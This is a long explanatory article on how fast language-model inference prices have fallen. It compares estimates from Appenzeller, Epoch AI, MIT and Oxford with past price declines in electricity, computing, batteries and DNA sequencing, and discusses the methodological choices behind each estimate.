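# Epoch AI on the falling price of language-model inference, compared with earlier technologies

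## Before 2025: how falling prices are measured, and four earlier cases

Language models, the AI programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, read text and write text in reply. Building a model is called training, and running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Companies charge for inference by the amount used, and its price has fallen very quickly since 2020. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that published estimates of the decline range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated it at about 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared that rate with those for electricity, computing, lithium-ion batteries and DNA sequencing, and judged it faster than all of them.

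Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what each study held fixed. The people who measured prices for the four earlier technologies faced the same problem.

### What a price series has to hold fixed

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. They quote prices in dollars per million tokens and often charge a higher rate for the text a model generates (output) than for the text sent to it (input).

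A list of such prices over time doesn't by itself show how much cheaper a given level of quality has become. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its GPT-3 model in late 2021. Three years later its leading model, o1, cost the same per million tokens of output, as Appenzeller (2024) pointed out in *Welcome to LLMflation*. But o1 could do far more than GPT-3, and by then a customer who wanted only GPT-3's quality could buy it elsewhere for a tiny fraction of $60.

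The usual approach is to track the lowest price of a fixed level of quality, measured by a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). The analyst picks a benchmark and a score that a model must reach, called the performance threshold, and finds the lowest price among the models on sale at a given date that reach it. Repeating this for successive dates gives the fixed-performance price. Epoch AI ran a version of this procedure on six benchmarks in March 2025. The cheapest model changes over time, typically from a large, older one to a small, newer one. This is intended, because the buyer cares about the score and not about which model achieves it.

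The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. Models differ in how many tokens they use, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that writes 500 tokens per answer costs a tenth of a cent per answer. A reasoning model priced at $1 per million tokens that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate working before answering costs a cent per answer, ten times as much.

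Once there is a series, the standard summary is the annual factor, the number by which the price divides each year:

annual factor = (old price / new price)^(1/years)

If a price drops from $10 to $1 in two years, it falls by an annual factor of the square root of 10, about 3.16, or 68% a year. The natural logarithm of the annual factor, here 1.15, is called the log rate. The halving time is ln 2 divided by the log rate, or roughly seven months.

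When someone describes one price as falling "twice as fast" as another, the comparison should use log rates. A price that falls 10-fold a year has a log rate of 2.30, double the rate above, so it falls as far in one year as the other does in two. This is hard to see in percentages, because an annual fall of 90% does not look twice as fast as one of 68%.

### Electricity and computing

Electricity prices need little adjustment for quality, because a kilowatt-hour in 1950 was much the same product as a kilowatt-hour in 1900. The price fell slowly, by about 6% a year relative to wages over the half-century after electricity's introduction, according to a footnote in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). Nordhaus wanted to show how badly electricity compares with computers, and called the match "cheetah-to-snails". Wages usually rise faster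 than prices in general, so electricity would have fallen by less than 6% a year against the general price level. The ratio that Roodman and Bye give for the century up to 1973 works out at about 5% a year. Both figures are averages over many decades, so they don't show whether the fall was steady.

For computing, Nordhaus needed a measure that covered both clerks adding columns by hand and the personal computers of 2006. He used the cost, in constant dollars, of a standard amount of computing work. He measured that work by addition speed for early machines, then by formulas that also included memory and multiplication, and then by modern benchmark suites. He chained these measures together on a scale where manual calculation equals one. Errors in the chain could become large over a trillion-fold change, so he checked it directly by timing an ordinary Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications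 and a trillion additions. The timings showed that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index gave a similar figure of 410 billion.

On this measure, the cost of computing fell about 7 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus puts the decline at 37% a year for 1945–1980 and 64% a year after 1980. These are log rates written as percentages (0.37 and 0.64), so the ordinary yearly falls are 31% and 47%. Costs fell quickly throughout but unevenly, at a log rate of about 0.22 between 1975 and 1985 and 0.74 in the following decade.

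Even for computers, the measured rate of improvement depended on the choice of test. When Nordhaus and a colleague compared two benchmark suites on the same 30 personal computers, sold within a single year, one suite gave a log rate of improvement per dollar of 0.24 and the other 0.38. They asked the suites' publishers why and got no explanation. Later estimates of how fast AI prices are falling also vary by benchmark, and the differences are much larger.

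Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 by comparing processors' release prices with their scores on an industry benchmark. The decline in the price of a given level of performance slowed sharply, from an average of about 36% a year in 2000–2005 to 19% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. (They publish base-10 logarithms, so their "19.5%" for the first period is the 36% given here.) Their four tests gave widely different results for the last period, from a fall of 11% a year to a rise of 15%. They also priced chips, whereas Nordhaus priced whole computers, so their series is not an exact continuation of his.

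Computing also no longer relies only on ordinary processors. Graphics chips handle most AI computation, and their price relative to performance kept falling, by about 17% a year in 2015–2022 on Coyle and Hampton's figures. For chips sold specifically for AI, Epoch AI estimates that a constant dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, equivalent to a 33% yearly fall in price. This improvement was also uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then grew at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

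### Batteries and DNA sequencing

Lithium-ion batteries have been on sale since 1991 and are usually priced per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. Earlier studies estimated that prices fell by between 8.8% and 29% a year. Extending the various trends forward gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, collected 25 price series, traced them to their original sources where they could, and avoided mixing single cells with complete battery packs. They found that the inflation-adjusted price of cells had fallen about 97% since 1991, and by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. This is probably the steadiest decline of the four technologies, though it was interrupted around 1995 and 2008.

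But a kilowatt-hour of storage took up less space in 2016 than in 1992. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as part of what the buyer gets, the estimated price decline went from 13% to 17% a year. The higher figure seems fairer for a phone or car battery, and the lower one for a battery beside a solar farm, where space hardly matters.

The price of DNA sequencing fell fastest and least evenly. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the sequencing centers it funds. It publishes the cost of reading a million bases (the chemical letters of DNA) and the cost of sequencing a human genome. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, describes how the institute built the figures. A genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7.1 million in October 2007, $7,700 in October 2011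 and roughly $500 in 2022.

The cost fell abruptly in 2008, when the centers' reports switched from the older Sanger method to a new generation of machines. In the year to October 2008, the cost of a million raw bases fell about 104-fold, while the cost of a genome fell 21-fold. The two figures differ because the new machines read DNA in much shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together. NHGRI therefore assumed that a useful genome now required reading each base 30 times on average, up from 6. A series that ignored the lower quality of the raw bases would have overstated the fall about fivefold.

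The genome figure is a production cost at a few large centers, not a price anyone paid, and it leaves out quality control and most data analysis. For years the centers mostly sequenced other organisms, and NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rate per base. The figure also isn't adjusted for inflation, though the cost fell so fast that ordinary inflation makes little difference. *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (Our World in Data, 2023) reproduces a version that was corrected for inflation.

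Converted to the same terms, the rates are as follows.

| Series | Period | Annual factor | Fall per year | Halving time | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, relative to wages | First half-century | 1.06 | 6% | 12 years | 0.06 |
| Computing | 1945–1980 | 1.45 | 31% | 1.9 years | 0.37 |
| Computing | 1980–2006 | 1.90 | 47% | 1.1 years | 0.64 |
| Ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 1.57 | 36% | 1.5 years | 0.45 |
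| Ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 1.23 | 19% | 3.4 years | 0.21 |
| Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 1.03 | 3% | 21 years | 0.03 |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 33% | 1.7 years | 0.40 |
| Lithium-ion cells | 1992–2016 | 1.15 | 13% | 5 years | 0.14 |
| Genome sequencing | 2001–2007 | 1.53 | 35% | 1.6 years | 0.43 |
| Genome sequencing | 2007–2011 | 5.5 | 82% | 5 months | 1.71 |
| Genome sequencing | 2011–2022 | 1.3 | 22% | 2.8 years | 0.25 |

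Sequencing prices fell by an average factor of about 1.8 a year over the full two decades, but that average fits none of the three periods well. Comparing a few years of AI prices with sequencing gives very different results depending on whether one uses that average or the rate for the four years after October 2007.

### The first well-known claim for language models

In a November 2024 post, Guido Appenzeller of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that AI prices were falling 10-fold a year and called the trend "LLMflation" (LLM for large language model). Appenzeller measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of school and professional subjects, on which guessing earns about 25 out of 100. Appenzeller took old price lists from the Internet Archive, averaged input and output prices where they differed, and found the cheapest model each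 month that reached a given score. The search covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes the models themselves and any company can host them and compete on price.

In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only choice at a score of 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model reached the same score at $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or exactly 10-fold per year. Appenzeller gave the example of someone who talks for ten hours a day, every day of the year. A model of GPT-3's quality could now process all those words for about $2, compared with around $2,000 at the 2021 price.

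A score of 42 is low, so a score of 83 is the more useful test. No model reached 83 before GPT-4 in March 2023. The price of that performance had fallen about 62-fold in twenty months, or about 12-fold per year, roughly the same rate as for a score of 42.

Appenzeller acknowledged several weaknesses in his analysis. Developers can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a cheap model look better than it is. Some scores came from runs whose prompts included several worked examples, so the scores were not all strictly comparable. In any given month, another model may have been slightly cheaper than the one he used. He also thought prices might fall more slowly in future, because the decline had many causes, including better chips, smaller models, lower-precision arithmetic and thinner profit margins, and not all of them could continue at the same pace.

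Andreessen Horowitz has an obvious interest in the matter because it invests in technology start-ups, and its post ends with the claim that this is a great time to be an entrepreneur. That is more a reason to check the numbers than to dismiss them, and other people can check them because they are based on archived price lists.

The starting date is more questionable. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the general public in November 2021, but it had been selling access to a smaller group of developers since 2020 at the same $60. Counted from 2020, the 1,000-fold fall is about 5-fold a year instead of 10-fold. The log rate is then roughly 1.6 instead of 2.3, or about two-thirds of the headline rate. The score of 83 doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence, even though it covers less than two years.

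Appenzeller also compared prices per token rather than the cost of an answer. This probably made little difference on MMLU, because the post left out results from models that wrote out their reasoning, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. It matters much more for a model like o1, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

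## March 2025: Epoch AI's measurement across six benchmarks

Appenzeller's main figure of 10-fold a year came from a single multiple-choice test. In March 2025, Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, in which Ben Cottier and three colleagues applied a similar method to six benchmarks and many levels of performance. They found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It ranks first in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a list of its most viewed work, and later studies of AI prices usually begin with a comparison to it.

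### The prices

Most of the prices came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks what providers charge for them. The team added prices from Epoch AI's records for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 models. The final trends are based on 36 different prices, nine of them from those records. When the team knew a provider had changed a model's price, it recorded the new price as a separate observation with its own date.

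To get one price per model, the team followed the convention that Artificial Analysis used at the time, a weighted average with three parts input to one part output:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

A model that costs $1 for input and $5 for output has a blended price of $2. These weights suit a customer who sends three times as much text as they receive. Artificial Analysis has since changed the weights, and its *Benchmarking Methodology* now assumes seven parts cached input (text the provider has already processed, usually at a discount), two parts new input and one part output. The weights affect the measured trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT analyzed Artificial Analysis prices from mid-2025 and found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. A customer who pays mainly for long answers would therefore have seen a slower fall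 than the blended price suggests.

Epoch AI used the developer's own price for models that had one, such as OpenAI's. For open-weight models without one, it used the median price across the companies hosting the model, so the "lowest price" in the analysis is not always the lowest a customer could find. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis based on the same price source, found hosts charging from $0.90 to $9.50 for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model. Epoch AI's table lists it at $3.50.

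The dates may also contain errors. Artificial Analysis lists current prices, so if a developer cut a price before Epoch AI first recorded it, Epoch AI may have dated the lower price to the model's release.

### From scores to a trend

The six benchmarks cover quite different abilities:

- MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Appenzeller used
- GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science questions at PhD level
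- MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems
- MATH level 5, a set of harder ones
- HumanEval, a programming test
- Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and their votes produce a rating like those in chess

The team went through each benchmark's scores in date order. Whenever a model beat every earlier score, its score became a performance threshold. On GPQA Diamond, for example, this produced thresholds of 33% (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo), 53% (GPT-4o) and 56% (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

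For each threshold, the team then sorted the models by release date and kept a model only if it was cheaper than every earlier model that scored at or above the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, at $0.72 in July 2024, easily passed GPT-4's 33%. It still dropped out, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had already passed for $0.13. What remained was a series of record-low prices, and the team fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

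ln(price) = a − b × years

Here *b* is the log rate and e^b is the annual factor. The team chose a line through the logged prices because it fit much better than a line through the unlogged prices on a standard statistical criterion. They also required at least four record lows per threshold, which left 21 trends.

The team excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, from these trends. These models use so many more tokens that the team thought it misleading to compare them with others on price per token at equal scores. The trends therefore don't cover the highest levels of performance in early 2025, which only reasoning models had reached.

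### GPT-4's level on science questions

Epoch AI's lead example was the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. Six models set record lows at or above GPT-4's score.

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
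| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

From first to last, the price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, and the formula for the annual factor gives

(37.50 / 0.12)^(1/1.75) ≈ 27

The fitted line gives a fall of about 40-fold a year instead, because it uses all six prices. It starts well above GPT-4's price and ends below that of Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft.

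A straight line doesn't fit these prices well. The record low fell 46-fold in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then hardly moved for seven months. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the slope, based on the six prices, runs from about 2-fold to about 800-fold a year. This interval is only a rough guide because it treats the prices as independent, although each had to be lower than the last. The evidence for a very large fall is strong, but the estimate of 40-fold a year is much less certain than it looks.

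The threshold is also low. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's notes on its testing, and GPT-4 scored only eight points higher. The team had no direct result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed the same score as for the June version, because the two had performed similarly on many other tests.

### Where 9-fold and 900-fold come from

The fastest trend is for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. It rests on four models:

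- GPT-4o, at $7.50 in May 2024
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $6.00 in June
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19 in September
- Phi 4, at $0.12 in December

The price fell about 62-fold in seven months, and the fitted line turns this into roughly 900-fold a year.

Most of that depends on Phi 4, which scored 53%, exactly the threshold. If it had scored one point lower, the next record-low prices would have been $0.48 for DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) later in December and $0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The same calculation would then give a price decline of about 150-fold a year.

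A difference of one percentage point is well within the error of these scores. The team compared 33 GPQA Diamond results that both Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis had produced, and they differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. The standard error of Epoch AI's own scores is about 3 points. Differences in laboratories' testing methods can shift scores by even more. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported 65%, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Yet the thresholds of 50%, 53% and 56% give price declines of about 47-fold, 900-fold and 250-fold a year. It's hard to believe that prices fell at such different rates for three nearly identical levels of ability.

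Annualizing a short series of record lows can also raise the calculated rate of decline, because the series ends at the last record and leaves out any later period without a new one. Phi 4 was still the cheapest qualifying model when Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the data, came out in February 2025. Using only the first and last prices, the 62-fold fall works out at almost 1,200-fold a year if the period ends at Phi 4's release, and about 280-fold a year if it ends in February.

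The slowest trend is for a score of 71% on HumanEval, and it is much more regular. GPT-3.5 Turbo set that threshold in June 2023 at $3.25. Five more record lows followed over eighteen months, ending with Phi 4 at $0.12, a 27-fold fall. The price fell about 9-fold a year, whether calculated from the first and last prices or from the fitted line. The rate is low partly because the series starts with a model that was already cheap. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored higher on this test than the far more expensive GPT-4, at least in the results the team used.

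### Differences between tasks and between periods

The analysis's title attributes the unevenness to tasks, but the trends also start at different dates. The table below gives all 21 annual factors. Epoch AI states two of them, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and the rest are calculated from its published fitted prices.

| Threshold set by | First price | MMLU | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH level 5 | Chatbot Arena |
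|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nov 2021 | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | 16 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar or Jun 2023 | 9 | 9 | – | 18 | – | 10 |
| GPT-4 | Mar or Jun 2023 | 16 | 37 | 40 | – | 73 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 36 | – | 47 | 170 | 160 | 240 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | – | 900 | 700 | 700 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | – | – | 250 | – | – | – |

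The GPT-3 row gives nearly the same rate as Appenzeller found from the same starting point. In the rows below it, later and higher thresholds mostly have faster rates, regardless of benchmark. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's level, prices fell 9- or 10-fold a year on three very different tests. At GPT-4o's level, the slowest of the four rates is 180-fold a year. Grouping the 21 log rates by the model that set the threshold accounts for about 85% of their variance, compared with about 47% when they are grouped by benchmark. The two shares overlap because some benchmarks have older thresholds than others.

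The rate of decline still depends on the task. All five trends in the GPT-4 row start at $37.50 within three months of each other, but the price falls 16-fold a year in the slowest and 76-fold in the fastest. The difference comes from how soon a cheap model matched GPT-4 on each benchmark. Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.50, did so on GPQA Diamond within a year. On MMLU, no model under $2 did so until Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost two years after GPT-4's release. Small models probably have more trouble with MMLU because it tests a wide range of factual knowledge.

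Models reached the harder thresholds later, so the table can't separate a threshold's date from its difficulty. The team partly separated the two by removing every price from before January 2024 and fitting the lines again. The median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates generally rose even for levels of performance that models had reached before 2024. The team concluded that price falls had recently sped up across performance levels and benchmarks.

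Only some of the price declines sped up. When the exercise is repeated on the published prices, the annual decline for GPT-4 Turbo's level on MMLU rises from 36-fold to nearly 200-fold. But the decline for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond slows from 40-fold to about 25-fold, and the decline for GPT-3's level on MMLU slows from 12-fold to between 3- and 4-fold. By 2024, GPT-3's level of performance cost only around ten cents per million tokens. The acceleration therefore seems to have been mainly at higher levels of performance, where prices still had a long way to fall. *The Price of Progress* later also found faster declines at higher scores, though its overall estimates are lower.

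The 21 trends also provide less evidence than 21 independent trends would. Their 119 points come from only 36 prices, and nine of the trends end with Phi 4 at $0.12. The GPT-4o trends on MATH-500 and MATH level 5 use the same four models at the same prices, so they are effectively one trend counted twice. The median of 50-fold fairly summarizes the team's findings, but it depends on which thresholds qualified. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all occurred in the past year and might not persist.

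### Tokens per answer and training to the test

The team also checked whether the cost of running a whole test had fallen as fast as the price per token. It estimated six cost trends from Epoch AI's own benchmark runs, which record how many tokens each model processed. Epoch AI's published code, *Trends in LLM inference efficiency on downstream benchmarks*, includes both this calculation and the main one.

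Evaluation costs fell at similar rates to prices per token. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and price per token fell 400-fold. (The main analysis gives about 250-fold for the same threshold, presumably because the check used a different set of models.) On a log scale, these rates are 5.3 and 6.0, a difference of about 12%, so price per token was a reasonable stand-in for cost for the models of that period. Later studies that count the whole cost of a task and include reasoning models mostly find slower falls.

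It is harder to rule out that developers trained models on the test questions, a problem Appenzeller also acknowledged, or more subtly used their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training. Either practice would make prices appear to fall faster than they really did. Epoch AI's team thought the use of benchmark knowledge in training had become more common since 2024, the same period in which measured prices fell fastest. Epoch AI warns particularly about MATH level 5, which has one of the 700-fold trends, because many developers have trained models on similar mathematics.

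Chatbot Arena is less vulnerable to training to the test because its users write their own prompts, so developers have no fixed set of answers to train on. They can still tune a model to produce the kind of reply that people vote for. At GPT-4's level and above, the price declines measured on Chatbot Arena range from 76-fold to 240-fold a year. Training to the test may have inflated the highest figures, but it is unlikely to explain most of the overall decline.

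Benchmarks also don't measure some things that customers pay for, such as speed. If the dataset missed a cheaper model, the record-low prices would change, but the team thought this unlikely to matter much because the cheapest models at a given level of performance tend to be well known.

### How much was profit margin

A price can fall because a model costs less to run or because its provider accepts less profit. Epoch AI didn't model the causes of the decline. It thought shrinking margins might explain part of it, but found no clear evidence that they did.

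MIRI roughly estimated the margin on GPT-4 by taking a rumored design for the model and working out what hosts in late 2024 would charge to run something of that size. Depending on which host's prices it used, GPT-4's price of $37.50 was between 2 and 18 times the cost of running it, and MIRI settled on a range of 1 to 10 times. If GPT-4 sold close to cost, the 312-fold price fall on GPQA Diamond needs no correction for its margin. If GPT-4 sold at 10 times cost and Phi 4 sold at cost, margins would account for a 10-fold part of that fall. The remaining 31-fold over 21 months is about 7-fold a year, well below the 27-fold a year that the uncorrected prices give.

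Gundlach and colleagues argued that competition probably caused much of the fastest declines (100-fold to 1,000-fold a year). They looked separately at open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models. Using the cheapest host for each model, they found that prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year at different performance levels on a harder version of MMLU, averaging about 12-fold. Prices across all models had fallen much faster at the high end.

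That comparison is suggestive, but it relies on open-weight prices being close to cost. MIRI found that hosts' prices for the same open-weight model often differed 10-fold, which is odd for a competitive market, and some of the cheapest hosts may have been selling at a loss to win customers. Once competition has removed a provider's margin, only lower costs can sustain further price cuts, so a trend that owes much to shrinking margins will eventually slow.

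## April 2025 to September 2026: measurements that count the whole cost of a task

Epoch AI's March 2025 trends excluded reasoning models, which had the highest scores at the time. Later studies included these models by accounting for both the number of tokens used for a task and the price per token.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so each answer costs one cent. A year later, a reasoning model gets the same score at $1 per million tokens but uses 5,000 tokens per question, so each answer costs half a cent. The price per token has fallen 10-fold, but the cost of an answer has fallen only 2-fold.

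The price per token can also understate how much the cost of a task has fallen, because newer models sometimes reason more briefly. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly 3-fold in eight months, even though each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more than three times as much.

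### Cost per correct answer

A model that is cheap per attempt can still be expensive if most attempts fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divided the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of a correct answer

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, the buyer needs four attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is 8 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

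The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer can recognize a correct answer for free. Checking is free on a benchmark with an answer key, but not in most paid work. OpenAI recommends a similar calculation to businesses in *A scorecard for the AI age*, but also counts the cost of employee time, human review and rework, which may not get cheaper when tokens do.

For each problem, Erol and colleagues took the cost of the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert, then averaged these costs over all the problems in a test. Their data run from May 2024 to February 2025. *The Price of Progress* reports that this average fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

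The AIME figure looks too low. In Erol and colleagues' own results, an average AIME problem cost $14.01 when the choice was between GPT-4o and an expert, and $2.03 when it was between o3-mini and an expert. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3-mini was available by February 2025, so the cost fell about 7-fold in roughly nine months.

Much of that saving probably came from no longer paying experts. A problem that no model can solve counts at the expert's price, so its cost drops sharply once a model solves it. Frontier cost-of-pass (the paper's term for this minimum) therefore falls both when AI gets cheaper and when it replaces people, while a fixed-performance price measures only the fall in AI prices.

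### The MIT estimates

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, has the most detailed estimates of task costs up to late 2025. The team collected archived copies of Artificial Analysis's price pages from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the lowest price for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens Epoch AI recorded each model using on a benchmark. If a model's price changed, they counted the new price as a separate observation. The largest sample, for the benchmark GPQA Diamond, has 138 observations of 93 models.

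Instead of choosing thresholds, the team fitted an equation to all scores at once:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

Here logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost of a given score changes over time, and the annual factor is e^(−β₂).

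The main estimates use only models on the cost frontier, leaving out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table gives annual factors, with 90% intervals for the main estimates.

| Benchmark | Models on the cost frontier | 90% interval | All models | Open-weight models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME papers, 2024–2025 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
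| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 | – |

The team summarizes these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where the estimate comes from only 13 observations and its interval includes no change and even a rise. The other intervals may be too narrow, because the regression treats observations as independent even though several can come from the same model.

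A single factor per benchmark also hides large differences between performance levels. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The team gives three reasons why its estimates are lower than Epoch AI's from March 2025. It counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, it studied a later period, and it had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The token count surely matters for reasoning models. The larger number of models also helps, because a single cheap release such as Phi 4 can no longer determine a trend.

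The later period is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Epoch AI's median trend became steeper when it excluded prices from before 2024, so a later start doesn't by itself give a slower fall. For the period to explain the gap, the decline would have to have slowed after February 2025, when Epoch AI's data ended. Part of the gap may come from fitting one rate to every score. On a log scale, the highest band's 31-fold decline is nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's median 50-fold decline.

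### Margins, hardware and algorithms

The MIT team also tried to separate the causes of the decline. Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models near cost, so if prices fell faster for models sold only by their developers, that would suggest shrinking profit margins.

On GPQA Diamond the difference is small, 5.3-fold for all frontier models against 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. On the AIME papers it is much larger, 11.7-fold against 4.7-fold. If margins explain the whole difference, they account for about 9% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME, measured in log rates, but the intervals overlap so much that neither share is reliable. The team also saw a sudden price drop among closed models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, with no similar drop among open ones, and suspected that competition caused it.

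The team estimated the effect of better algorithms by removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight factors, which left a factor of about 3 a year. "Algorithms" here means everything except hardware, including better training data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output).

The hardware adjustment divides by 1.43 when it should divide by 1.3. The team cites Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, as evidence that the cost of fixed performance falls 30% a year, which gives a divisor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But if a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, the cost of a fixed amount falls to 1/1.3 of its previous level, a drop of 23%.

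| Hardware assumption | Divisor | GPQA Diamond | AIME papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 30% a year (as published) | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar rises 30% a year | 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Performance per dollar rises 49% a year | 1.49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's newer estimate for AI chips sold in 2023–2025. It brings the result back to about 3-fold, so the error hardly affects the conclusion. The newer estimate may overstate the hardware gain, though, because it covers newly bought chips, while hosts also run older ones.

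The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When *The Price of Progress* includes every open-weight model instead of only those on the cost frontier, the GPQA Diamond factor drops from 4.6 to 1.2, with an interval that includes a price rise. After the team's hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85, which leaves no measured algorithmic gain. The team attributes this to many developers aiming for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test. That is reasonable, but the 3-fold estimate then describes the best value on sale rather than the typical model.

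### Why a price index falls more slowly

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured AI prices the way a statistical agency might measure inflation and arrived at a much lower estimate.

Statistical agencies often track the price of the same product from month to month. Measured this way, AI prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers seldom change a model's price after release. Customers benefit mainly when a better model is released at a similar price, which this method doesn't measure.

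Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of constant quality. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability number for each model and fitted this equation to posted prices:

ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

The monthly terms δ trace the price of constant capability. They show a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. (The paper's first version gave falls of 10% for identical models and 52% after quality adjustment. Zhu replaced those figures because they included August 2026, when the source of the price data changed.)

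A fall of 40% is an annual factor of only 1.7, partly because the index covers all the models on sale. Suppose two models reach a certain score in January, both at $10 per million tokens. In December a third matches them at $1, while the first two still sell at $10. The lowest price has fallen 10-fold, but the same-product index hasn't changed. An index that averages the logged prices of all three models has fallen about 2.2-fold.

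Zhu's main index also gives every listing equal weight, whether or not anyone uses it. Zhu had 2025 usage records for 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when weighted by tokens used. The sample is too small and unusual to replace the main estimate, but it suggests that the average listing is a poor guide to the price declines active buyers experienced.

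Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. Its price fell 37% a year for levels above the January 2025 median and 57% for levels above the 75th percentile, which are annual factors of 1.6 and 2.3. Both factors are still far below the MIT estimates, so averaging doesn't fully explain the difference.

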